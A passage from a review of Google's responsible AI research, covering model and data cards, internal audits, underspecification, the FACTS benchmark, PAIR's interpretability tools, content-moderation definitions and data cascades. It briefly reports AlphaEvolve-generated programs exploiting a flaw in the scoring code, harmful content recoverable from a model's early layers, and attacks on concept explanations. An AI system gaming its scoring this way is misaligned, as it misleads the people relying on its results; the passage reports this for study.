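Results for smaller groups are less certain. If a detector makes 10 errors on 100 older women, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 17 percent, so the researchers asked for confidence intervals. Splitting results by group also requires labels for race, gender or skin type. These labels are sensitive, and annotators often guess them from a photo. The researchers recommended using labels people chose for themselves, or stating clearly that the labels recorded other people's perceptions.

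The split results showed that when the smile detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men than among women, so it did not meet equality of opportunity. Mitchell's team concluded that it suited tasks such as picking out cheerful photos but might be a poor choice for a diverse public.

The other card describes Toxicity, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The researchers inserted the names of different groups into the same template sentences, some abusive and some harmless. Version 1 was bad at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones when they contained "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". Version 5, which Jigsaw had worked on to reduce this bias, performed much more evenly across groups. Each release needs its own card, because the card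 for version 1 would have misled anyone using version 5.

### Data Cards

Faults like those in Toxicity often begin in the training data. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed a counterpart to model cards for datasets. Over two years they wrote 22 cards with 12 teams at a large technology company and organised the recurring questions into 31 themes, including a dataset's funding and known biases in its contents.

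The template covers a theme at three levels of detail, called telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For sensitive personal attributes, the telescope question is whether the dataset contains any. The periscope question is whether the team collected them on purpose, and the microscope question is why they did and how that might affect the dataset's use. Teams found microscope questions the hardest because the answers depended on knowledge nobody had written down. Those answers also helped people assess risks and plan how to reduce them.

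Many teams copied a finished card for a similar dataset, along with its errors, and entered "N/A" when they were unsure. Reviewers' comments were vague at first but became more useful when Pushkarna and colleagues had them rate each card on five dimensions, such as accountability and risk, and give evidence for each rating.

In one case study, a team had labelled 100,000 boxes around people in 30,000 photos with each person's apparent gender and age. The card showed that nearly 40 percent of the age labels were "unknown", and reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable. The team traced the unknown labels to small boxes, since 30 percent of all boxes covered less than 1 percent of their photo, and added a section about box sizes to the card.

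Another team was building a set of biographies from many countries to test translation models. Writing the card took about 20 hours and made the team rethink how it had chosen the data and how it defined gender. This lengthened the project, but the researchers judged that the work improved the dataset.

### An internal audit in five stages

A model card usually describes a finished model. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an audit that a company's own employees carry out during development, when the company can still change or cancel the product. Employees can inspect the training data and earlier versions, while outside auditors often see only the output of a released product. Raji was by then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, and her co-authors worked at Google.

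"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrates an internal audit procedure, called SMACTR after its five stages, with an invented company that wants photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

1. In scoping, the auditors establish the product's purpose, the company's principles and the people it could affect. For the booth, the worst outcome they expect is that some customers are excluded or dissatisfied.
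2. In mapping, they interview the people who work on the product and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists how a product could fail and with what consequences. The booth could fail autistic customers or people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less usual.
3. In artifact collection, they gather documents such as the model card and a datasheet about the training data, and fill in what is missing. The datasheet shows that 77.8 percent of the people in the training photos were 45 or younger.
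4. In testing, they try to trigger the failures on their list and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. The detector performs worse for under-represented groups, and the booth also handles sensitive facial data.
5. In reflection, auditors and engineers agree on changes, such as training on more varied photos and switching the automatic trigger off unless the customer chooses it. They file the documents so that others can later reconstruct the decisions.

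A second hypothetical client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A child could die if the tool misses a case, and a false alarm could separate a family, so the audit could lead to the project being cancelled.

Both clients are fictional, so the paper shows how to carry out an audit but provides no evidence that audits catch faults. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that nobody has settled how close error rates must be across groups. They also seem to have made an error in their own example, where they describe the people in CelebA as 85.8 percent darker-skinned. That is probably the figure for lighter-skinned people. If so, an engineer who relied on it would collect more photos of the wrong group. Outsiders can rarely check Google's own launch reviews for such errors.

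### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same source as the training data. Many models can score equally well on such a test, and the training process has no way to choose between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification.

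Their simplest case is an epidemic. In its early days, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. With made-up values, *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5 give a rate of 0.2 a day, and so do *β* = 0.25 and *D* = 20. Both fit the early data equally well. At the peak, however, the share of the population infected at once is

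1 − (1 + ln(*βD*)) / (*βD*)

The figure is 15 percent for the first pair and 48 percent for the second. Forecasters cannot tell the two forecasts apart from early case counts, although hospitals would need to plan very differently for each.

To look for the same problem in large models, the researchers trained the same model many times and changed only the random seed, which sets things like its starting parameters. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, then ran stress tests, which change the input in a specific way. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

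| Test | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos (ImageNet) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The lower averages are unsurprising because the researchers used the strongest distortions available. The important result is that ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones. A copy one standard deviation below the average would classify 17.3 percent of pixelated photos correctly, and a copy one standard deviation above it would classify 22.1 percent correctly, even though their scores on ordinary photos could be almost identical. A copy's score on ordinary photos was also a poor predictor of its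 score on distorted ones.

The same variation affected bias. The team built 100 versions of BERT for judging how similar two sentences are, and their scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The team then measured how strongly each version's associations between gender and occupation correlated with the actual share of women in American jobs, and the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied much more on gender stereotypes than others, which the ordinary test did not reveal.

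Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. The same experiment with a skin disease model gave weaker evidence. Accuracy for one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain, but the researchers described that analysis as exploratory.

The results in a model card apply to one trained copy of a model. If a developer trains the same design again on the same data, the error rates for particular groups may change even when the overall score does not.

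### How Google measures factual accuracy

Language models need their own stress tests, particularly for false statements. One early test measures what a model knows without looking anything up. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrected wrong answers and removed repeated questions from an OpenAI benchmark, leaving 1,000 questions.

Google Research, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for machine learning competitions, released a broader set of tests that December. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

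- Grounding tests whether a long answer keeps to a document that the user supplies, such as a legal text or medical study.
- Multimodal consists of questions about images. An answer must include the essential facts that people listed beforehand and contradict none of the known facts.
- Parametric consists of short questions that the model must answer from memory, with answers that appear in Wikipedia.
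- Search gives every model the same search engine and asks questions that usually take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of a television series.

The overall FACTS score is the average of the four accuracy figures. The table gives the percentages for the top three models and for Claude 4.5 Opus, which ranked sixth.

| Model | FACTS score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
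|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro led because of its memory and its use of search, but it was worse than its predecessor at keeping to a document. The researchers selected hard questions, and for Parametric they kept only those that five openly available models had all failed. The scores therefore don't mean that the best model gets about a third of everyday questions wrong.

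Accuracy also counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer. On Parametric, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent, but GPT-5 declined 13.3 percent of the questions and o3 declined 1.9 percent. GPT-5 therefore got about 31 percent wrong and o3 about 41 percent, so GPT-5 is the better choice for a user who would rather have no answer than a false one.

Language models score the answers, and some of these judges are Google's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers on Parametric, including its own. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel that also included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same. The judge for images is less reliable. Human raters agreed with only 63 percent of the contradictions it found, so small differences in the Multimodal scores mean little.

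The public can use 3,513 of the questions, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Kaggle keeps the others private and runs the tests itself, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. In the most recent scores, which Mikhail Doroshenko reported in his newsletter in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 67.71 percent overall and 85.56 percent on Search. GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76.17 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Multimodal with 46.86 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8 in December was higher than the March leader's overall score, so the results or the list of models must have changed in the meantime, and the two figures are not directly comparable.

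### What developers leave out

Most published model cards are incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

| Section of the card | Cards that fill it in (%) |
|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 |
| Limitations | 17.4 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 |

Developers mostly describe how they built a model and skip the test results that Mitchell and colleagues put at the centre of a card. Better-known models have similar gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ten cards with published ethics guidelines and found that developers concentrated on capability and reliability and neglected fairness and explainability. Half the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, so the sample was, if anything, favourable.

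Automating model cards helps only where someone has already written the information down. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) used a language model to fill in cards from a project's files, and it left many more sections empty without the research paper. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) presents a tool that instead prompts developers to complete the card, particularly the ethics section, while they are still building the model.

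Google has also fallen short of the practice its researchers proposed. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But Google opened the model to all users of the Gemini app within days, and people need a card when they start using a model.

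Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told TechCrunch that it contained too little information to verify whether Google was keeping its safety commitments. Google published a longer report at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a safety reporting pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

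Google's disclosure is about average for the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by researchers at Stanford, gave Google a score of 41 on its 100 indicators, against an average of 40.69 for 13 companies. Google scored 47 in 2024, when the average was 58, but the researchers have since changed the indicators and added companies, so part of the fall reflects those changes. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the scores also depend on effort.

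### Whether documentation changes decisions

There is little evidence that documentation changes decisions. The clearest example is the translation team that revised its dataset while writing a Data Card. That account comes from the cards' designers, who described their evidence as anecdotal.

In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to work with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems, and gave 11 of them a datasheet describing it. Those 11 raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. This shows that documentation can help people notice a problem, though the sample was small and no real product depended on the outcome.

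The Hugging Face researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and found a moderate increase in downloads. This may mean that people found the models easier to understand, but it does not show that anyone chose a safer model or rejected an unsuitable one. To measure that, a company could require cards for a random selection of its projects and compare how often it later corrected, delayed or cancelled projects with and without cards.

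## PAIR: tools for understanding models and tests with users

A model card contains the results its writers chose to publish, but people who work with a model often have their own questions, such as why it misjudged a case or what it would have predicted if one detail had been different. Since 2017, Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) has built tools for investigating such questions and tested several with users.

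### From Google Brain to Google DeepMind

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Google Brain launched PAIR on 10 July 2017. Their announcement, *PAIR* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2017), named three groups PAIR was meant to help: the engineers and researchers who build AI, professionals such as doctors and farmers who might use AI at work, and the general public. By May 2023 PAIR was part of the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team in Google Research. Its co-leads at the time, Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry, described its software, interactive essays for the public and research on prompt writing in *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Dixon and Terry, 2023).

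Google moved its responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind in April 2024, and PAIR's best-known researchers now publish from there. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians, lists Dixon, Viégas and Wattenberg under Google DeepMind. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) lists five of its seven authors there too, and they still share their code under PAIR's name.

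It is unclear whether PAIR survives as a separate team. Lucas Dixon's undated Google Research staff profile lists him as having "previously" co-led it. Another undated version lists him as both co-lead of PAIR and a Google DeepMind scientist, so the group probably kept its name for a while after the move.

### An income prediction in Facets and the What-If Tool

PAIR's first tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, let users examine data before training a model on it. Overview summarises every column of a dataset, and Dive draws each record as a dot that the user can sort and colour by any column. PAIR later built both into the What-If Tool, which also lets users examine a trained model.

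*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the tool with a neural network and a simpler linear model, both trained to predict from US census records whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Wexler and colleagues loaded 500 people's records into the tool. One person had a capital gain, a profit from selling assets, of $3,411. The linear model put this person in the high-income group, but the neural network gave a score of 0.336, below the cut-off of 0.5.

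A user can investigate the disagreement without writing code. Changing the capital gain to $20,000 and rerunning the network raised the score to 0.991, which seems reasonable. The tool can also find the most similar person who received the opposite prediction. That person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain, which is puzzling if larger gains indicate higher income.

A chart of the network's score across all possible capital gains resolved the puzzle. The network had learned to treat a small gain as a sign of low income, a large gain as a sign of high income, and a gain of zero as weak evidence either way. This is probably because 90 percent of the people had a capital gain of zero, as Facets Overview shows, so a zero is little help in predicting a person's income.

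To find the most similar person, the tool divides the difference in each numerical column by that column's standard deviation and adds up the results. Suppose the standard deviations are 13 years for age, 12 hours for the working week and $7,000 for capital gains. Two people who differ by 2 years, 10 hours and $3,411 are then

2/13 + 10/12 + 3,411/7,000 = 1.47

apart. If they also differ in a category such as occupation, the tool adds the probability that two randomly chosen people would share the same occupation. These weights are a convenience, and a different choice could produce a different "most similar" person.

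The What-If Tool can also split results by group and set a separate cut-off for each. In the census example, it achieved demographic parity between the sexes by lowering the cut-off for women and raising it for men. It also offers equality of opportunity, which the paper describes as an equal share of correct predictions among people the model places in the high-income group. That is equal precision, not the condition Hardt and his co-authors proposed, so the description is probably a mistake.

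Over 15 months, Wexler's team tested early versions with four teams and eight individuals at Google, who used the tool on their own models for two to three weeks. Later the researchers ran a workshop for five beginners and another at Harvard for more than 70 people. They had hoped to reach journalists and activists, but learned from the tests that users needed a trained model and a dataset to start, so they narrowed the audience to people with some machine learning experience.

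The strongest evidence that the tool helps comes from a researcher studying a model already in use at a large technology company. The researcher had expected one input to matter, but its chart was flat for every record. A bug had kept the input from reaching the model, and nobody had noticed until then. An engineer comparing two medical models found a different bug, which had swapped patients' first and last measurements.

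### Tools for language models, and the Guidebook

Text is harder to edit systematically than a table. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that combines several methods of studying language models. Google now calls it the Learning Interpretability Tool, or LIT. It can highlight the words that most influenced a prediction, generate altered versions of a sentence and compare two models side by side. A 2023 version also accepts tables and images, so an analyst could load the census records into it.

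Suppose the income model also used a written job description and gave a low score to "not a junior clerk". LIT would let the analyst see whether "not" affected the score, delete it and run the model again. Tenney's team did this with film reviews, using a version of BERT that correctly classified all 56 test sentences containing "not". In the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie," removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, as it should. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, so the model was responding to the combination of words.

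The tool's developers also studied a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. In sentences about occupations where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model correctly linked male pronouns to the worker 83 percent of the time and female pronouns only 37.5 percent of the time. These are demonstrations, and the developers did not test whether other people using the tool would find the same faults.

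Suppose the developers of the income model add a language model that explains each estimate to the person concerned, and then train a new version of that language model. As with LaMDA's replies, the explanations have no answer key, so the developers could use another language model to judge which version's explanation is better for each of several hundred people. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for examining such judgements.

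The judge's ratings range from 1.5 ("A is much better") to −1.5 ("B is much better"), and developers usually average several ratings per prompt. If four ratings are "A is better" (1.0) and two are "B is better" (−1.0), the average is 0.33, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so version A wins. If the two dissenting ratings were "B is much better", the average would be 0.17 and the result a tie. A single win rate for the whole model doesn't show these details. LLM Comparator breaks the win rate down by type of prompt, groups the judge's stated reasons into themes and counts the phrases that one version uses more often.

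Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool on their own models for 45 minutes each. One participant checked the judge by hiding its scores and trying to predict them. Another noticed that the new model gave only code where the old one also explained it, then found the same pattern in other coding prompts and in the judge's reasons. A third searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which often mean a model has refused a request. The participants used the summaries to find patterns but still read individual answers, partly because the judge was not always right.

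PAIR has also published advice on design. Its *People + AI Guidebook*, which first appeared in 2019, is for teams deciding how an AI product should behave, and three of its rules apply to the income example:

- Decide whether to automate a task or to help a person do it. People often want to stay in control when the stakes are high, so an official might use the estimate as one piece of information and make the decision personally.
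- Help users trust the system to the right degree. A bare score of 0.336 may mean nothing to an official, who needs to know which data the model used and when it tends to be wrong.
- Plan for errors. Someone with a wrong estimate should be able to correct the record or ask a person to review it.

### TCAV: measuring the influence of a concept

With a table, the analyst can change one meaningful entry, but the inputs of an image model are pixels, and a single pixel means little. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a way to measure how much a concept such as stripes affects a model's answers. They presented it at a conference in 2018 under the name TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. It works on a finished network without retraining it:

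1. The analyst collects pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. The computer runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that one chosen layer produces for each picture. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* has length 1, stands at right angles to the boundary and points towards the concept's side.
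3. For each photo *x* of a class, such as zebras, the computer measures how the network's zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of *v*. If *f*(*x*) stands for the activations and *h* for the calculation that turns them into the zebra score, this sensitivity is *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which *S*(*x*) is above zero.
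5. The computer repeats the process, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and checks whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Suppose a layer produces only two activations, which average (5, 4) for the striped pictures and (1, 1) for the random ones. If both sets are spread evenly around their averages, the boundary is at right angles to the line between the averages. That line runs in the direction (4, 3), which has length 5, so *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The gradient ∇*h* is how fast the zebra score rises with each activation.

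| Zebra photo | Gradient | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 2) | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 |

For photo 1, moving the activations by 0.1 towards stripes raises the zebra score by about 0.22. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

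The last step is necessary because any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some direction. Suppose the score for stripes stays near 0.75 whichever random pictures the computer uses, while the scores for dots are 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The dot scores average 0.5, as expected for a direction unrelated to zebras, so the analyst discards dots. In one layer of a real network, dots at first seemed important for zebras, but the test rejected them.

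The score counts only whether a sensitivity is positive, so photo 2 counts as much as photo 1. Over 500 runs, even an average of 0.52 could pass the test. A concept that passes has a consistent influence, but that influence may be small.

Kim's team applied the method to two widely used image classifiers. As expected, stripes mattered for identifying zebras and the colour red for identifying fire engines. The concept "female" mattered for identifying aprons, although nobody had trained either network to recognise gender.

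To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each. The word always matched the picture for one network and was less reliable for the others. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without words to see which had relied on the words. The TCAV scores for pictures and words closely matched the results.

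The researchers used the same networks in a test with 50 people recruited online. Participants looked at saliency maps, a common type of explanation that marks the pixels that most affected a network's answer, and judged whether the picture or the word had mattered more to the network. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. People who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as people who were right. This is good evidence against relying on the two kinds of saliency map in the test. The researchers did not show TCAV scores to a comparable group, so the experiment doesn't show how well people understand those.

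The researchers tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that a sign more typical of moderate disease was influencing its mild grade. A doctor who saw the result said she would want the model to give that sign less weight for the mild grade.

### Patchscopes: describing a language model's vectors in words

TCAV can measure only the concepts an analyst thinks of testing. *Patchscopes* (2024), which Dixon co-wrote, presents a more open-ended method that uses a language model's own ability to write text to describe its internal vectors. The researcher runs a source prompt through a model and copies the vector for one token at one layer, then runs a second prompt, the target, and replaces one of its vectors with the copy. The text the model writes next is the description.

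In the phrase "the river bank", for example, attention should have added information about rivers to the vector for "bank". To check, a researcher could use a target prompt with a few short definitions, such as "oak: a tree" and "violin: an instrument", followed by a placeholder word and a colon, and put the "bank" vector in the placeholder's position. If the model then wrote "the side of a river", the vector contained that meaning at the chosen layer. Repeating the test with vectors from earlier layers would show where the meaning first appeared.

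The source and target models can be different, so a more capable model can describe the vectors of a smaller one. Several older methods, which translated a vector directly into likely next words, are special cases of Patchscopes with particular choices of prompt, layer and model. They worked poorly on early layers, a weakness that Patchscopes can reduce. Another paper on Dixon's profile applies a related idea to safety. Even when a model's reply was harmless, the researchers could sometimes extract harmful content from its early layers.

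The target model generates the description, so it may fill gaps with information about banks from its training. A sensible check is to insert the vector from "the savings bank" and see whether the description changes. TCAV's comparison with random pictures has a similar purpose.

### Agile Deliberation: helping moderators define a category

Users of all these tools already know what the model should do. Content moderators often don't, because categories such as "unsafe image" have no agreed boundary. For *Agile Deliberation* (2025), a Google Research paper written with the University of Washington, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues interviewed five moderation experts and studied 20 of their written definitions. The experts typically began with a rough idea, then searched for borderline images and revised the definition in response. They had the most difficulty finding good borderline images.

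The researchers built this routine into a tool. The user types a category, such as "healthy food", and a language model proposes subcategories to include or exclude, such as fresh fruit and fried fast food. In each round, the system shows at least five images that raise the same doubt, such as salads with creamy dressing. It favours groups of images that have produced useful feedback or that the user has rarely seen. The user labels the images and may add a comment, such as "a light drizzle is fine". A language model drafts several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that best matches all the user's labels so far. The definition serves as the prompt for an image classifier, so improving the definition also improves the classifier.

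Nine people from the researchers' organisation each did two sessions of about 90 minutes. They used this tool in one session, and in the other they searched for images and edited the definition by hand. They defined a different category in each session, either healthy food or "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After defining a category, each participant labelled 200 new images, and the researchers measured how closely the classifier's labels matched theirs. The table gives average F1 scores, with 1 as the maximum.

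| Category and method | Classifier with the short description only | Definition expanded automatically | Definition by the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the tool | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the tool | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Participants using the tool raised the F1 score by 10 or 11 points over the short description. Wang and colleagues report an average lead over automatic expansion of 7.5 percent in the abstract and 7 percent in the results, and the table is consistent with 7 points. The evidence that the tool beats working by hand is weaker. For "paid to play", the gain was 11 points with the tool and 8 by hand, a difference smaller than the usual spread between participants. For "healthy food", the group working by hand started at 0.82 and had little room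 to improve.

The gain came from precision. In the paid to play category, precision rose from 0.35 to 0.57 and recall fell from 0.80 to 0.63. If 100 images belonged to the category, the first classifier would find about 80 and wrongly flag about 150 others, while the improved one would find 63 and wrongly flag about 50. This trade-off suits a company that worries more about removing harmless images than about missing harmful ones.

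Participants reported significantly less effort with the tool (3.11 on average, against 4.67 by hand) and less stress, and all nine preferred it. They found it only slightly easier to write a comprehensive definition (4.11 against 4.00). Working by hand, they tried about seven searches each and tended to stick to one kind of borderline case, such as healthy food that had been fried. The tool was therefore probably most useful for showing them borderline cases they would not have thought of.

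These results do not show that moderators would agree with one another. Each classifier learned one person's definition, and the very different starting scores for healthy food suggest that the definitions varied widely. A platform needs a single rule that many moderators apply consistently, and the study did not test whether the tool helps a group write one.

### Explanations that mislead

The most serious criticism of explanation tools is that a convincing explanation can be wrong. The saliency-map experiment is direct evidence of this, and Kim's team also cited research in which networks with random parameters produced maps similar to those of trained networks. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a study from outside Google, describes attacks on concept methods, in which small changes to the example pictures can make an irrelevant concept seem important.

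Simplified accounts of a model's inner workings carry a similar risk. In another study Dixon co-authored, researchers trained small Transformers to handle nested brackets and then built simplified versions of them. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar data but often differed on new kinds of input, such as deeper nesting. Someone who studied only the simplified versions could therefore wrongly predict how the originals would behave on unfamiliar input, where predictions are most useful.

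PAIR's researchers partly address this by treating an explanation as a guess and testing it. In the film review example, LIT's highlighting suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered, and the researchers then changed both words to see what happened. The What-If Tool avoids much of the problem because it shows the model's actual output for an edited record. But an edited record can be unrealistic. A person with a capital gain of $20,000 would probably differ from one with $3,411 in other ways too, so the new score may not apply to any real person.

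### Small studies and little evidence from products

Six people tested LLM Comparator and nine tested Agile Deliberation, all recruited from the researchers' own company. Samples this small are common in software design research and can be enough to learn how people work and what confuses them. They are too small to measure how much a tool improves decisions, and colleagues may judge a tool more kindly than strangers would.

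In a newer, larger study, Bäuerle and colleagues observed 11 mathematicians from outside the company for three months as they ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The programs sometimes raised the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring code, so the researchers added a check for known tricks and a short trial run, which let users correct a badly stated problem before starting a search that could take days. Several participants published new results, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much the interface contributed.

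Deliberate Lab is free software that makes it easier to run large live experiments in which groups of people and language models talk, vote or negotiate. It requires no programming. In 12 months, 88 experimenters used it with 9,195 participants, according to Qian and colleagues. Researchers could recruit people in the same way to test explanation tools.

The evidence from products is mostly usage figures and anecdotes. In LLM Comparator's first three months, more than 400 people at Google used it to analyse over 1,000 comparisons, and large teams built it into their testing process. The bugs found with the What-If Tool show that such tools can improve a real model. Neither paper reports how often developers changed a model because of what they saw, or how many faults they would have found with a spreadsheet instead.

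## Interviews, surveys and rating studies across countries and groups

PAIR's researchers mostly tested their tools on Google employees. Other teams in the division interviewed developers and activists outside the company, or paid people in many countries to judge a chatbot's replies. These teams found problems that no benchmark had measured. The results depend heavily on who took part and how the researchers recruited them.

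### How bad data causes later failures

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who build AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, landslide detection and suicide prevention. Twenty-three worked in India or mainly on Indian projects, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviews took place by video between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

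The researchers were looking for data cascades, in which a fault in the data goes unnoticed and causes larger problems later. In one case, developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease. The models failed in real use because small specks of dust on an image made them miss the disease.

Of the 53 interviewees, 49 described at least one cascade and 24 described two or more. The researchers traced the cascades to four causes.

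| Cause | Interviewees affected (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the physical world | 54.7 | Dust on a medical image |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4 | Developers deciding alone which medical records to discard |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1 | Health workers collecting data on top of their main job |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8 | Missing notes that made months of robotics data useless |

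Some cascades took two or three years to surface, according to Analytics India Magazine, which also mentioned image sensors moved by the wind. By the time a cascade surfaced, a team might have to collect its data again or abandon the project. The researchers blamed the field's incentives, because developers win recognition for new models while data work counts as routine. The paper's title makes the same complaint.

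The study is good evidence of how cascades happen, in several countries and many kinds of project, but weak evidence of how often they happen. Although 92 percent of interviewees reported a cascade, that share isn't a failure rate. The researchers found people through developer groups, professional networks and personal contacts, and these people may have been unusually interested in data problems. Uganda and Ghana had one interviewee each, and 45 of the 53 interviewees were men. The study had no comparison group of low-stakes projects, so it doesn't show that cascades are worse in high-stakes work.

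Much of the data developers use in 2026 comes from other models. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), another interview study, extends the question to labels and texts that models produce, judgements by models that grade other models, and the information an AI agent collects as it works. A cascade could also start in this data. If a model that grades answers gives long ones higher scores, and developers train the next model on the top-scoring answers, the new model will learn to write long answers whether or not users want them.

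### Why American fairness categories fit India badly

For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts. All had worked for 10 to 30 years with marginalised communities or on social justice, and 24 lived in India. The team also analysed news reports, policy documents and AI systems already in use there.

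The fairness criteria that Hardt and his co-authors worked on compare a model's decisions between groups. These comparisons assume that the data list the relevant groups and that each record describes one person. The interviewees explained why both assumptions often fail in India.

About half of Indians had no internet access at the time, most of them women, people in rural areas and Adivasis (members of India's indigenous tribes). Data from phones and apps left them out. Where records exist, they may describe the wrong person, because women often borrow phones and men often answer household surveys for women. One researcher had studied women who expected credit scoring to be biased against them and so borrowed and repaid money in the names of male relatives. A lender's records would attribute those repayments to men, so an audit by gender would underestimate how well women repay, whichever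 criterion the auditors chose.

Fairness research had mostly dealt with race and gender, while discrimination in India also follows caste, religion, region and class. A surname can reveal caste or religion. Postcodes, which often indicate race in the United States, are less informative in India because slums and expensive houses can share one. A computer scientist pointed out that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village. An auditor who checked an Indian lending model only for the usual American proxies could easily miss discrimination by surname.

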